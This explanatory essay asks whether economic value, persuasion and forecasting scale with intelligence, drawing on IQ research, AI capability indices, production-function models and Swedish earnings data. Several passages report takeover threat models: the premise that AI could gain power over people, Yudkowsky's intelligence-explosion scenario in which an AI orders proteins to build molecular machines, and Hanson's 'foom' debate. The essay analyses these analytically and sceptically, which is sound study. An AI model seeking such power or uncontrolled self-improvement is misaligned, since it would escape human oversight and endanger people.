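# Do economic value, persuasion, invention and forecasting accuracy scale with intelligence?

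## What it means for value and influence to scale with intelligence

The returns to intelligence are how much an outcome improves when a person's cognitive ability or an AI system's capability increases by a given amount. The outcome may be income, inventions, forecasting accuracy, or the number of people persuaded by an argument. Value and influence scale with intelligence if these returns stay large as intelligence rises, including past the level of the most able people. Both hopeful and fearful predictions about advanced AI often assume that they do.

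### Two arguments with a shared premise

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a well-known version of the hopeful argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. One of his reasons is that a tiny number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same ones repeatedly, which suggests that the discoveries come from skill rather than random search. Another is that many discoveries could have been made sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

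Amodei thinks five things limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from laws and people, and the laws of physics. Some of these are what economists call complements to intelligence, meaning that a shortage of either one limits what more of the other can add. In his example, particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so smarter physicists might not get much further. He therefore proposes asking, for each task, how much being smarter helps and how soon.

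One argument for fearing very capable AI is that it could gain power over people. *Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, states the argument's premise that an agent's ability to control the world increases rapidly with its intelligence. If that premise were false, people could stay safe by remaining more numerous and physically stronger than the machines. The poster had seen no attempt to quantify the relation, and suggested looking at how many software vulnerabilities researchers of differing intelligence find, or comparing successful politicians' intelligence with their height or looks.

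Amodei uses the same definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is about its dangers. But the two arguments rely on high returns to intelligence in different ways. The benefits could be enormous if returns were high in medicine alone, whereas power over people requires an advantage over opponents, who have numbers, institutions and perhaps AI of their own. A reader could consistently accept steep returns in biology and doubt them in persuasion. Both arguments also involve speed and the number of copies, since a million fast copies of a merely competent researcher would get a lot done. Studies of clever people provide evidence about how much better each copy would be, but very little about the effect of having a million of them.

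### Measuring ability in people

General cognitive ability, or g, is the common factor behind a person's scores on many different mental tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904 after studying pupils at a village school in Berkshire. He found that children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, even in subjects as different as mathematics and telling musical notes apart, as the economist Garett Jones recounts in *Hive Mind*. On a modern test, g accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people. Narrower skills and chance account for the rest, so an employer who only needs good prose would want to know more than one overall score.

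IQ is a test score on a scale where the population mean is 100 and the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean, is 15 points. When scores follow the bell curve, someone at 115 is one standard deviation above the mean and outscores about 84% of people, and someone at 130 outscores about 98%.

The bell curve of IQ scores is partly a convention. Test designers traditionally rank people by raw score and then fit the ranks to the curve. An IQ of 150 therefore does not mean 50% more intelligence than average, and the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal only by definition.

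### Measuring capability in AI models

Researchers can measure an AI model by the resources used to train it or by how well it performs. The usual measure of resources is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. In mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Compute is only a rough guide to ability, because developers keep changing how they use it. Ability also depends heavily on post-training, the further training that turns a base language model into an assistant or adapts it to a task. DeepSeek made its R1 model by post-training the same base model that underlies its V3, but R1 scores 139.7 in Epoch AI's table of model scores and V3 scores 133.1.

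Those scores come from a capability index, one number per model combined from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Single benchmarks stop being informative once the best models approach full marks, and few models have taken all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper whose method the index applies, solves this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. The formula, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it, is

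expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares it to an IQ test and explains that its designers fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component captures about half the variance in benchmark scores, much as the general factor g does for people's scores on mental tests. That component may not reflect one underlying ability, because the scores would look nearly the same if developers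 were training many unrelated skills at once to meet customer demand. The analysis also found a faint second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models were distinctive for being good at multi-step computer tasks and less good at vision and advanced mathematics. This is weak evidence that the skills are separate. If they are, a rise in the index need not bring a rise in persuasion or business sense.

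A standard deviation of human ability cannot be converted into a number of ECI points, even though IQ and ECI scores look alike. An IQ of 130 is a rank among humans, while an ECI of 130 is defined as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 forum essay, gives a deeper reason. Human brains resemble one another, and so do language models, so each group has a common axis along which its members differ. But the two axes are different, so IQ tests would do a poor job of separating AI models, as would AI benchmarks of separating people.

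The essay also disputes the spacing within the index. Epoch AI holds that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay argues that the spacing depends on the choice of the S-shaped formula above, and that other formulas would fit the scores about as well. This objection seems right, but it leaves the ordering of models largely intact. Evidence that better models persuade better can therefore hold even if the spacing is wrong, though evidence that the gains are speeding up or slowing down may not.

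### Four shapes a relation can take

"Scales with intelligence" can describe very different curves. The table shows four invented ones, with an input that grows tenfold at each step.

| Shape | Rule in this example | Input 1 | Input 10 | Input 100 | Input 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | one tenth of the input | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Logarithmic | starts at 10, gains 5 per tenfold increase | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
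| Threshold | 0 below an input of 500, 100 from there on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Saturating | 100 × input / (input + 10) | 9 | 50 | 91 | 99 |

In a proportional relation, each unit of input adds the same amount to the outcome. In a logarithmic relation where each tenfold increase in input adds 5 points, going from 100 to 1,000 takes a hundred times as much extra input as going from 1 to 10, for the same gain. In a threshold relation, the outcome is failure below some level of input and complete success above it; finding a proof or breaking into a secure system can work this way. In a saturating relation, the outcome flattens towards a ceiling as intelligence increases and other inputs stay fixed, and economists have models of why this should happen.

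Benchmarks saturate because scores can't exceed 100%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, Epoch AI's formula gives an expected score of 25% at an ECI of 140 and 72% at 150. On the same curve, going from 150 to 160 adds about 23 percentage points, and going from 160 to 170 adds about 4. With a steeper slope, the same rise would take fewer ECI points, and a very steep slope would be hard to tell from a threshold.

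Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the measure. When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the match held, the same progress that forms a straight line on the ECI would be a sevenfold increase in time horizon every year.

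Logarithmic returns are disappointing for someone with a fixed budget, but they produce steady gains when the input grows exponentially. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. At that pace, the logarithmic row of the table would gain 3.5 points every year. If compute instead started at 1 and grew by 1 each year, the first 5 points would take nine years and the next 5 would take ninety.

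The steady gain can continue only while developers have enough money, chips and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the successor to a $100 million training run today would cost over $50 billion in five years.

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that economic and social value grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases linearly. Exponential growth would be enough to offset the logarithm, because every tenfold increase in resources would then multiply value by a constant factor. Altman claims faster growth than that but gives no measurement to support it. The scaling laws he cites are backed by plenty of data, but they relate resources to model performance, and the dispute is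 over how performance relates to value.

### What a correlation says

Most evidence about people comes as a correlation, written r, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. According to Jones, the heights of identical twins are almost perfectly correlated, brain size and IQ are modestly correlated, and height and IQ are weakly correlated.

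If ability and income correlate at r = 0.3, a person one standard deviation higher in ability has a predicted income 0.3 standard deviations higher, or $6,000 if the standard deviation of income is $20,000. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in income (the square of its standard deviation) that ability accounts for, here 9%.

If IQ explains 9% of the variance in income and both follow a bell curve, someone with an IQ of 115 out-earns someone with an IQ of 100 about 59% of the time, little better than chance. The correlation matters more at the extremes. A person with an IQ of 130 has about a 3.5% chance of reaching the top 1% of incomes, compared with 0.7% for a person of average IQ.

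Correlations weaken when a study covers only people already selected on ability, such as physicists or senior managers, an effect called range restriction. If selection halves the spread of IQ, a correlation of 0.3 between IQ and income falls to about 0.16, even though each additional IQ point still goes with the same extra income. A weak correlation within an elite is therefore poor evidence that ability has stopped mattering there. The same caution applies to claims of a plateau among top earners. In AI data, a wide range of ability can instead inflate correlations. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, but warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases will tend to agree, since a 2025 model outscores one from 2019 on almost any test.

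### Three gaps in the evidence

A correlation between ability and earnings does not show that ability raises earnings. Able people may earn more because of their ability, or because prosperous parents gave them both better schooling and better connections. Jones notes that taller people score slightly higher on IQ tests, yet nobody concludes that height makes a person smarter. Comparisons between AI models have a similar problem. A newer model usually has more training compute, newer data and different post-training, so a better result does not show which of these caused it.

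**From the human range to beyond it.** Suppose an outcome averages 50 and rises by 10 for each standard deviation of ability. A straight line and an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 both fit. Within two standard deviations of the mean, where about 95% of people lie, they differ by at most about one point. At ten standard deviations above the mean, the line reaches 150 and the curve 98. No sample of people, however large, could settle which is right at that level.

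Chess is one of the few fields where machines have far surpassed the best people, and the benefit of their extra skill depends on the opponent. The forum essay notes that the top programs now never lose to a human. But more skill has gained them almost nothing against equally careful opponents, because they draw with each other so reliably from the normal starting position that tournament organisers give them lopsided openings to get decisive games.

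**From a test to the world.** Developers can tune a model for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may overrate some models as a result. Even an accurate score may mean little in a firm where every decision waits on a committee, and a survey taken minutes after a persuasive conversation doesn't show how people will vote a month later. Tests can also understate differences that matter in the world. The essay's example is the footballer Zinedine Zidane, who did not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder than an ordinary professional. Yet the best players are orders of magnitude ahead of the rest in earnings and championships, perhaps because a tournament gives nearly everything to whoever is slightly better.

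## What economic theory predicts about returns to intelligence

Economists use formulas to calculate output from the amounts of inputs, usually labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment). If they treat intelligence as a separate input, they can calculate how output changes when intelligence increases and everything else stays fixed. The result depends mainly on how well intelligence can substitute for the other inputs.

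### A ceiling on output

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, make this calculation for AI. Konrad Kording is a neuroscientist and Ioana Marinescu a labour economist, and they wanted to know why computer scientists and economists disagree so sharply about AI and growth. They split the economy into an intelligence sector, for work that people can do remotely, and a physical sector, for work that needs a body or a machine on the spot. Surgery and classroom teaching are physical in this sense, however much thought they take. Total output is

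Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where P is what the physical sector produces and I is what the intelligence sector produces. The weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the physical sector matters. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. They are complements if ρ is negative and substitutes if ρ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose P stays at 1 and τ is 0.5. With ρ = −1, output is 1 when I is 1, 1.82 when I is 10, and 1.98 when I is 100, and it never reaches 2. With ρ = 0.5, output is 1, 4.33 and 30.25 at the same values of I, and it keeps growing as long as I increases.

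The difference comes from the sign of the exponent ρ. When ρ is positive, I^ρ grows without limit as I grows. When ρ is negative, I^ρ shrinks towards zero, so only the physical term is left and output approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P. Kording and Marinescu illustrate this limit with a car factory, where smarter controllers reduce scrap and speed up the line until the machines reach their mechanical limits. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, their later article for general readers, compares this to a baseball batter who couldn't hit a ball that was out of reach, even with an infinitely clever brain.

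Faster progress in AI brings output close to the ceiling sooner but does not remove it. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months, whereas the capital used by American businesses grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. They argue that the rest of the economy is practically standing still compared with AI.

The argument therefore depends on ρ, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu use a value of about −0.67, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing. They reason that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles the intelligence input. The analogy is loose because factory workers do physical as well as mental work. The estimate also reflects ordinary differences between factories, so it may not hold if AI multiplies one of the inputs a thousandfold.

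Kording and Marinescu also cite signs of diminishing returns in practice, including the test scores of top earners, falling research productivity and the small time savings that office workers report from chatbots. Each is consistent with their model but has other possible explanations.

### How high the ceiling is

If ρ is negative, there is a ceiling, but it may be far away. The table applies the formula to several values of ρ and τ, with P fixed at 1. The second row uses Kording and Marinescu's baseline, and the third uses the weakest complementarity they test.

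| ρ | τ | I = 1 | I = 10 | I = 100 | I = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −2/3 | 0.2 | 1 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 6.0 | 33 | 163 | 9.8 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.25 | 266 | none |

With ρ = −0.1 the inputs are still complements and there is still a ceiling, but the ceiling would make no practical difference. The third row is much more like the fourth than the first, even though ρ has the same sign in the first and third. So the dispute is about how strongly the inputs complement each other, as well as whether they do.

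The weight τ matters almost as much. Kording and Marinescu chose 0.2 to illustrate a particular path for wages, and they say such weights are hard to determine from data. At their baseline ρ, the ceiling rises from 11 to 32 if τ is 0.1 and falls to about 5 if τ is 0.35.

Their full model also includes workers who move between the sectors and slightly diminishing returns in turning AI capital into intelligence. With the baseline values, output rises nearly sixfold as AI takes over every intelligence task, and unlimited further AI would roughly triple it again, all without additional physical capital. Kording and Marinescu present their result as a refutation of the "singularity", the idea that growth becomes explosive, and a finite ceiling does rule out unlimited growth from intelligence alone. But most people who use the word would count an increase in output to about 18 times its starting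 level as a singularity.

Workers might not share in the gain. In the baseline simulation, wages first rise because abundant AI makes the remaining human work more productive. They later fall as people who lose intelligence jobs crowd into physical ones. Easier substitution between the two sectors raises total output but lowers wages in this later period. If the stock of AI doubles every six months during the transition, wages rise throughout and then level off.

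### Whether the ceiling can move

So far P has been fixed, but an AI that is good at engineering could increase it by designing better robots and factories. One reader of Kording and Marinescu's article objected that robots could build more robots and quickly give AI as much physical influence as it wanted.

In the formula, doubling P doubles the ceiling. If P grew by 3.4% a year, the ceiling would double about every 21 years. If self-building factories doubled P every year, the ceiling would also double every year. Kording and Marinescu doubt that physical capacity can grow so fast. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. Manufacturing projects worth over $100 million take about 26 months to complete. These figures are a reasonable guide to the next few years, but a weaker one if AI takes over the engineering, because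 they all reflect engineering done by people.

Kording and Marinescu have another answer. If robots take over some physical work, the boundary can be redrawn to divide the economy into a machine domain and a human domain, and the same formula applies. The ceiling would remain, but the weight on the scarce human input would presumably fall, and the ceiling rises steeply as that weight falls. If machines could do everything, wages would go to zero. Kording and Marinescu think this is unlikely because complex robots are expensive and governments may restrict them.

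Technology can also turn physical tasks into virtual ones, as when a video call replaces a flight. Kording and Marinescu accept that this would in effect raise ρ over time, and that with enough of it, the people who expect explosive growth would be right. Kording is sceptical, and told Penn Today that "we kind of need actual stuff" until people move into cyberspace.

Amodei's essay is closer to this model than its optimism suggests, since he expects the slow outside world and missing data to limit what intelligence can achieve at first. He departs from the model in expecting intelligence to find ways around these limits over time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long P stays scarce, which a production function can't settle.

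### When small differences in ability pay a lot

In Kording and Marinescu's model, the variable I is an amount of cognitive work. They measure AI capital as computing hardware, adjusted for how fully people use it and how efficient the algorithms are, so a smarter AI counts in the same way as extra copies of the old one. The model leaves out jobs where no number of mediocre workers can replace one good one. Two older models cover such jobs, and in them a small difference in ability can make a large difference to output or pay.

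In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which making a product requires many tasks, and a mistake in any one of them ruins the product. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If ten workers each do their task properly 95% of the time, the product works 60% of the time (0.95^10 = 0.60). If each succeeds 99% of the time, it works 90% of the time (0.99^10 = 0.90). Raising each worker's success rate by four percentage points therefore yields about 50% more working products.

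Good workers are also worth more among other good workers. In a team of ten, replacing someone who does their task correctly 95% of the time with someone who does it correctly 99% of the time adds about 2.5 working products per hundred if the other nine are right 95% of the time, and about 3.7 if they are right 99% of the time. The best firms can therefore outbid the others for the best people, and pay varies more than skill does.

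Even here, the returns eventually flatten. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability per task raises the success rate of a ten-task product only from 90% to 99%, but it raises that of a hundred-task product from 37% to 90%. Greater reliability therefore remains valuable as long as there are longer and more delicate jobs worth attempting. One less reliable task can also cancel the benefit. If AI did nine of the ten tasks perfectly and a person did the tenth with 95% reliability, the product would work 95% of the time, and no improvement to the AI could raise that.

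Sherwin Rosen's 1981 model of superstars shows how small differences in talent can produce large differences in pay. It applies where customers won't accept several worse performers in place of a better one, and where one performer can serve many customers cheaply. If a million people each buy one recording for $10, and all of them choose a singer who is 1% better than her rival, she earns $10 million and the rival earns nothing. Yet the listeners are only slightly better off than if the rival had been the only singer available.

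AI companies fit these conditions fairly well, because a company with enough chips can offer a slightly better model to the whole world. Large profits for the maker of the best model would therefore be poor evidence that its extra intelligence had created much value. The profits are also not guaranteed, because they depend on what rivals charge. If the rival singer gave her recordings away, the star could charge only what the 1% difference was worth to her listeners.

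### Limits in the problem itself

The models above leave open whether an AI could be much more intelligent than people. The economist Noah Smith discusses this in an essay on his blog, Noahpinion. He was puzzled that AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, while the economy looked much the same. One possible explanation is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

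François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, makes this case in posts that Smith quotes. He regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, so improving it is like "making the ball rounder". He thinks people are wrong to imagine it as a quantity like height, which could increase forever. He also thinks clever people have not reached the limit. Machines will also have faster processing and better memory, but he argues that people can get much of the same benefit from notes, computers and other tools.

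Any fixed body of data must have such a limit, since nobody can extract information that isn't there. How close people are to the limit surely varies from task to task. People were far from it in chess. Smith suspects that they are close to it in choosing a restaurant, where the mathematician Terence Tao would give no better advice than any other sensible person.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply the idea to more consequential tasks. They think that few real-world tasks are like chess, where AI can far outperform people, and that elsewhere much of human error is irreducible because it comes from randomness in the task itself. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting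 tournaments and persuasion experiments have begun to test such claims.

Suppose chance alone makes 20% of some kind of forecast wrong, and trained people get 25% wrong. Perfect intelligence could then correct only 5 forecasts in every 100. If people got 40% wrong, it could correct 20. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion depends on the gap between people's error and the irreducible error due to chance being small, and irreducible error is hard to measure except by seeing whether anyone does better. Even a small gap can be worth a lot of money. An investor who wins 52% of 10,000 even-money bets instead of 50% ends up 400 stakes ahead.

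Forecasting is more limited in chaotic systems, where a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a large error in predicting the future. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by 3.3 days, and a thousand times more precisely by 10 days. The length of the forecast grows with the logarithm of the precision, and the added precision comes from better instruments. Smith quotes the writer Clifford Sosin making a similar point, that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but cannot produce new facts.

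Smith accepts that these limits may be real but still expects AI to raise productivity a great deal, for reasons that have little to do with AI being smarter than people. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, whereas companies can add artificial ones by building data centres. Adding artificial minds increases I in Kording and Marinescu's terms and is subject to the same limit, which is partly why Smith also stresses robots.

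Another of his reasons concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith argues that nobody fully knows how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of small tricks spread across many employees. AI could watch a factory through sensors and suggest many small improvements, some of which would work. This would get more out of the same equipment and so raise the ceiling itself. Each suggestion would still need a trial on a real production line, so the gains would come only as fast as the factory could run the trials.

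His most ambitious suggestion is that some regularities in nature are too complex for any person to grasp or explain but simple enough for AI to use. He calls these "cloud laws" and gives human language as an example, since language models write fluently although linguists never found compact rules for doing so. If such laws are common, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with good tools can match AI at science. So far, language is the only good example, and economics and turbulence are among the candidates.

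### Intelligence that improves itself

The models so far take the amount of intelligence as given. But an AI that could do AI research could use its intelligence to get more. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) calls the gains from doing this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

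He borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. For AI, k can stand for how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2 including the initial gain. If k is 0.9, the total is 10, and if k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006 when the reaction became self-sustaining, but the neutron level still doubled every two minutes.

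Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", k is below 1 because most problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance. Millions of artificial geniuses would then accomplish little more than one would. In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has arguably been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. In an "explosion", k is far above 1 because an AI can redesign its own mind, which no human inventor could do.

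Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion. His main evidence is that human evolution shows no sign of diminishing returns. The steps towards the modern human brain did not each take ten times as long as the one before. The brain also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though it uses a fifth of the body's energy, which suggests that better mental algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. He also thinks people are far from the best possible thinkers, since most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

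The evolutionary argument is good evidence against a strict rule that each gain in intelligence must be exponentially harder to achieve than the last. It is weaker evidence about AI, since evolving a brain and engineering a program may become difficult at quite different points, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. The example of multiplication is weaker still because a cheap calculator already makes up for this failing, which is Chollet's point about tools. Failings that no tool or team can correct would be stronger evidence.

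The economist Robin Hanson had been debating Yudkowsky on these questions since 2008. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson (2013) argues against the idea of a "foom", in which a single AI project takes over the world within days or weeks of starting to improve itself. He points out that dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, but that the overall rate has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He attributes these jumps mainly to better ways of sharing innovations, and notes that each spread its gains more equally than the one before. He sees an AI's ability to redesign itself as one more factor, so he thinks it unlikely to cause another jump by itself.

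Yudkowsky objects to this kind of argument because everyone can choose a different set of past events to compare AI with. Hanson replies that economists have spent decades testing their categories against real economies, and that newly invented categories deserve less trust until somebody observes an AI substantially improving itself. Three events are a small sample, and Hanson calls the resulting estimate weak. The estimate is stronger evidence against a lone machine in a basement taking over than against a general acceleration. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's earlier work predicts that the world economy will double in between a month and a year once AI does most of the work. Both therefore agree that the total returns could be enormous, but they disagree about whether one project would capture them.

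Complements can also limit self-improvement. AI research needs computers as well as ideas, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could improve its algorithms on the hardware it already has. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this case, in which hardware stays constant and better software alone sustains the feedback loop. Even if the loop worked, it would raise I, and output would still depend on P until the AI found a way to build things. This is why, in Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI soon orders proteins from a laboratory to make molecular machines.

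### Intelligence and power

Economic output grows when people cooperate, but power is partly a contest, and its returns to intelligence may be quite different. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that much talk of superintelligence overlooks this difference. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, and someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concluded that he had defined power instead, and that his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

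If intelligence means skill at abstract reasoning instead, the most powerful people do not have the most of it. Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading examples, because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. He argues that real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate. Making AI better at coding would do little to give it that kind of authority or trust.

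He also distinguishes what individuals gain from what their society gains. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. Trevithick is the opposite of Rosen's superstar, who earns far more than she contributes. Because personal earnings can overstate or understate the value of someone's intelligence, they are a poor guide to what a society gains from having cleverer people.

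Patel does not measure how intelligence relates to power, and looking only at heads of state can hide a relationship. One of his readers asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, some minimum level of intelligence is necessary, even though charisma, ambition and luck decide who wins among people above it. Such a threshold would fit Patel's examples as well as his own explanation does.

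Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary way, rather than one AI to outthink everyone. The same reader was not much reassured, because a single AI can copy itself and share its memories, which already makes it a collective. Human firms and governments spend much of their effort getting their members to work toward the same goals, and copying would solve that problem. But it would not give the copies legal authority or public trust, which they would have to win from people or find a way to do without.

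## Cognitive ability, earnings and job performance

Much of the best evidence on whether more intelligent people earn more comes from the Nordic countries. For decades their armed forces tested most young men, and researchers can match each man's score to his tax records from about 20 years later. These samples are very large but include almost no women. They show how men's pay varies with ability, but not whether ability causes the difference.

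### What a standard deviation of ability adds to pay

*The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2011) followed 14,703 Swedish men born between 1965 and 1974. At about 18, each man took a cognitive test of vocabulary, reasoning, spatial puzzles and technical understanding. He also had a 25-minute interview with a psychologist, who scored how well he would cope with military service and war. Psychologists gave higher scores for persistence, emotional stability, social skills and willingness to take responsibility. The paper uses the interview score as its measure of non-cognitive ability.

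In 2006, when the men were between 32 and 41, those who had scored one standard deviation higher on the cognitive test had 8.9% higher wages, and those who had scored one standard deviation higher on the interview had 6.9% higher wages. Both comparisons are between men with the same score on the other measure and similar ages, regions and family backgrounds. The two scores correlate at 0.39, and nobody knows how much of the wage difference linked to their overlap should be attributed to each. Attributing all of it to the cognitive test raises that test's figure to about 11%.

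Comparing only men with the same education and work experience lowers the cognitive figure to about 5%. That is the right figure for an employer choosing between two graduates, but it underestimates the total effect of ability on earnings, because able men are more likely to go to university and so reach better-paid work. Falch and Sandgren Massih's *The Effect of Early Cognitive Ability on Earnings Over the Life-Cycle* avoids part of this problem by using ability at age 10, before people choose how long to study. It compares that ability with earnings between the ages of 20 and 65 and finds that most of the return came through education.

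The Swedish results are typical of earlier research. Lindqvist and Vestman cite a review of 65 estimates from 24 studies, in which a one standard deviation increase in cognitive ability raised earnings by about 7% on average.

*The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) finds a larger gap in a much bigger sample, almost 1.2 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975. One standard deviation of ability was associated with about 20% higher annual earnings. This estimate controls only for year of birth, and annual earnings depend on how much a man works as well as on his wage. Ability and year of birth together accounted for only 5% of the variance in the logarithm of earnings. The 20% average gap is substantial, but earnings differ much more among men of equal ability.

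That 20% also falls to about 8% when Bastani and colleagues control for the men's education, and to 3% when they also control for which of 113 occupations the men work in. Ability therefore raises earnings mainly by getting people into better-paid occupations. This result is hard to apply to AI models, which don't spend years qualifying for a profession or get paid on its salary scale.

### Income from savings and investments

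Capital income (interest, dividends and realised capital gains) rises much more steeply with ability than earnings do. In the same Swedish data, among men who had any capital income, it was about 75% higher for each standard deviation of ability.

Having more to invest seems to explain only part of why cleverer men receive more capital income. Controlling for estimated past savings reduces the ability coefficient by only about a fifth, and controlling for whether they received an inheritance hardly changes it. The abler men also earned higher percentage returns on their assets. Family matters more for capital income than for earnings. When Bastani and colleagues compared brothers, the ability coefficient fell by about 42% for capital income and 22% for earnings. The fall may be larger for capital income because some parents pass on investment advice as well as money.

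The relation may be steep partly because an investor can apply the same good judgement to a thousand kronor or a million, while a nurse or an electrician can work on only so many patients or circuits a day. But ability accounts for no more of the variance in capital income than in earnings, again about 5% with year of birth included. Capital income varies so widely that an effect three times as large still leaves nearly all of the variation unexplained.

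### What non-cognitive ability adds

Cognitive ability helps men avoid unemployment less than it helps them succeed. In Lindqvist and Vestman's sample, about 9% of the men received unemployment support in 2006. One standard deviation of non-cognitive ability, as scored in an interview, lowered the chance of receiving it by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for cognitive ability. Men with higher non-cognitive ability also found new jobs sooner, by about 10 days per standard deviation, while cognitive ability made no detectable difference.

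The difference between the effects of non-cognitive and cognitive ability is largest among the lowest earners. Lindqvist and Vestman estimate that raising every man's non-cognitive ability by one standard deviation would increase earnings at the tenth percentile by 43%, which is two and a half to four times the effect of cognitive ability, depending on the controls. Among men with high interview scores, cognitive ability had no effect on the risk of very low earnings. Cognitive ability matters more than non-cognitive ability for earnings above the median.

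The balance also depends on the job. The table shows the average scores of three groups of workers, in standard deviations from the mean. It also shows how much wages rise with one more standard deviation of each ability among men with similar education and experience.

| | Unskilled workers | Skilled workers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cognitive score | −0.44 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Average non-cognitive score | −0.27 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
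| Wage gain from cognitive ability | 1.4% | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| Wage gain from non-cognitive ability | 2.7% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

Cognitive ability adds four times as much to wages in skilled jobs as in unskilled ones. Managers have notably high non-cognitive scores, but the sample includes only 978 managers, too few to tell whether cognitive or non-cognitive ability adds more to their wages.

Each ability also raises the return to the other, at least in pay, so a clever man gains more from his intelligence if he is also persistent and easy to work with. The interview score probably understates how much such traits matter, because psychologists' ratings are less consistent than written test scores. Correcting for this raises the estimated effect of non-cognitive ability on wages by about 30% and leaves that of cognitive ability almost unchanged.

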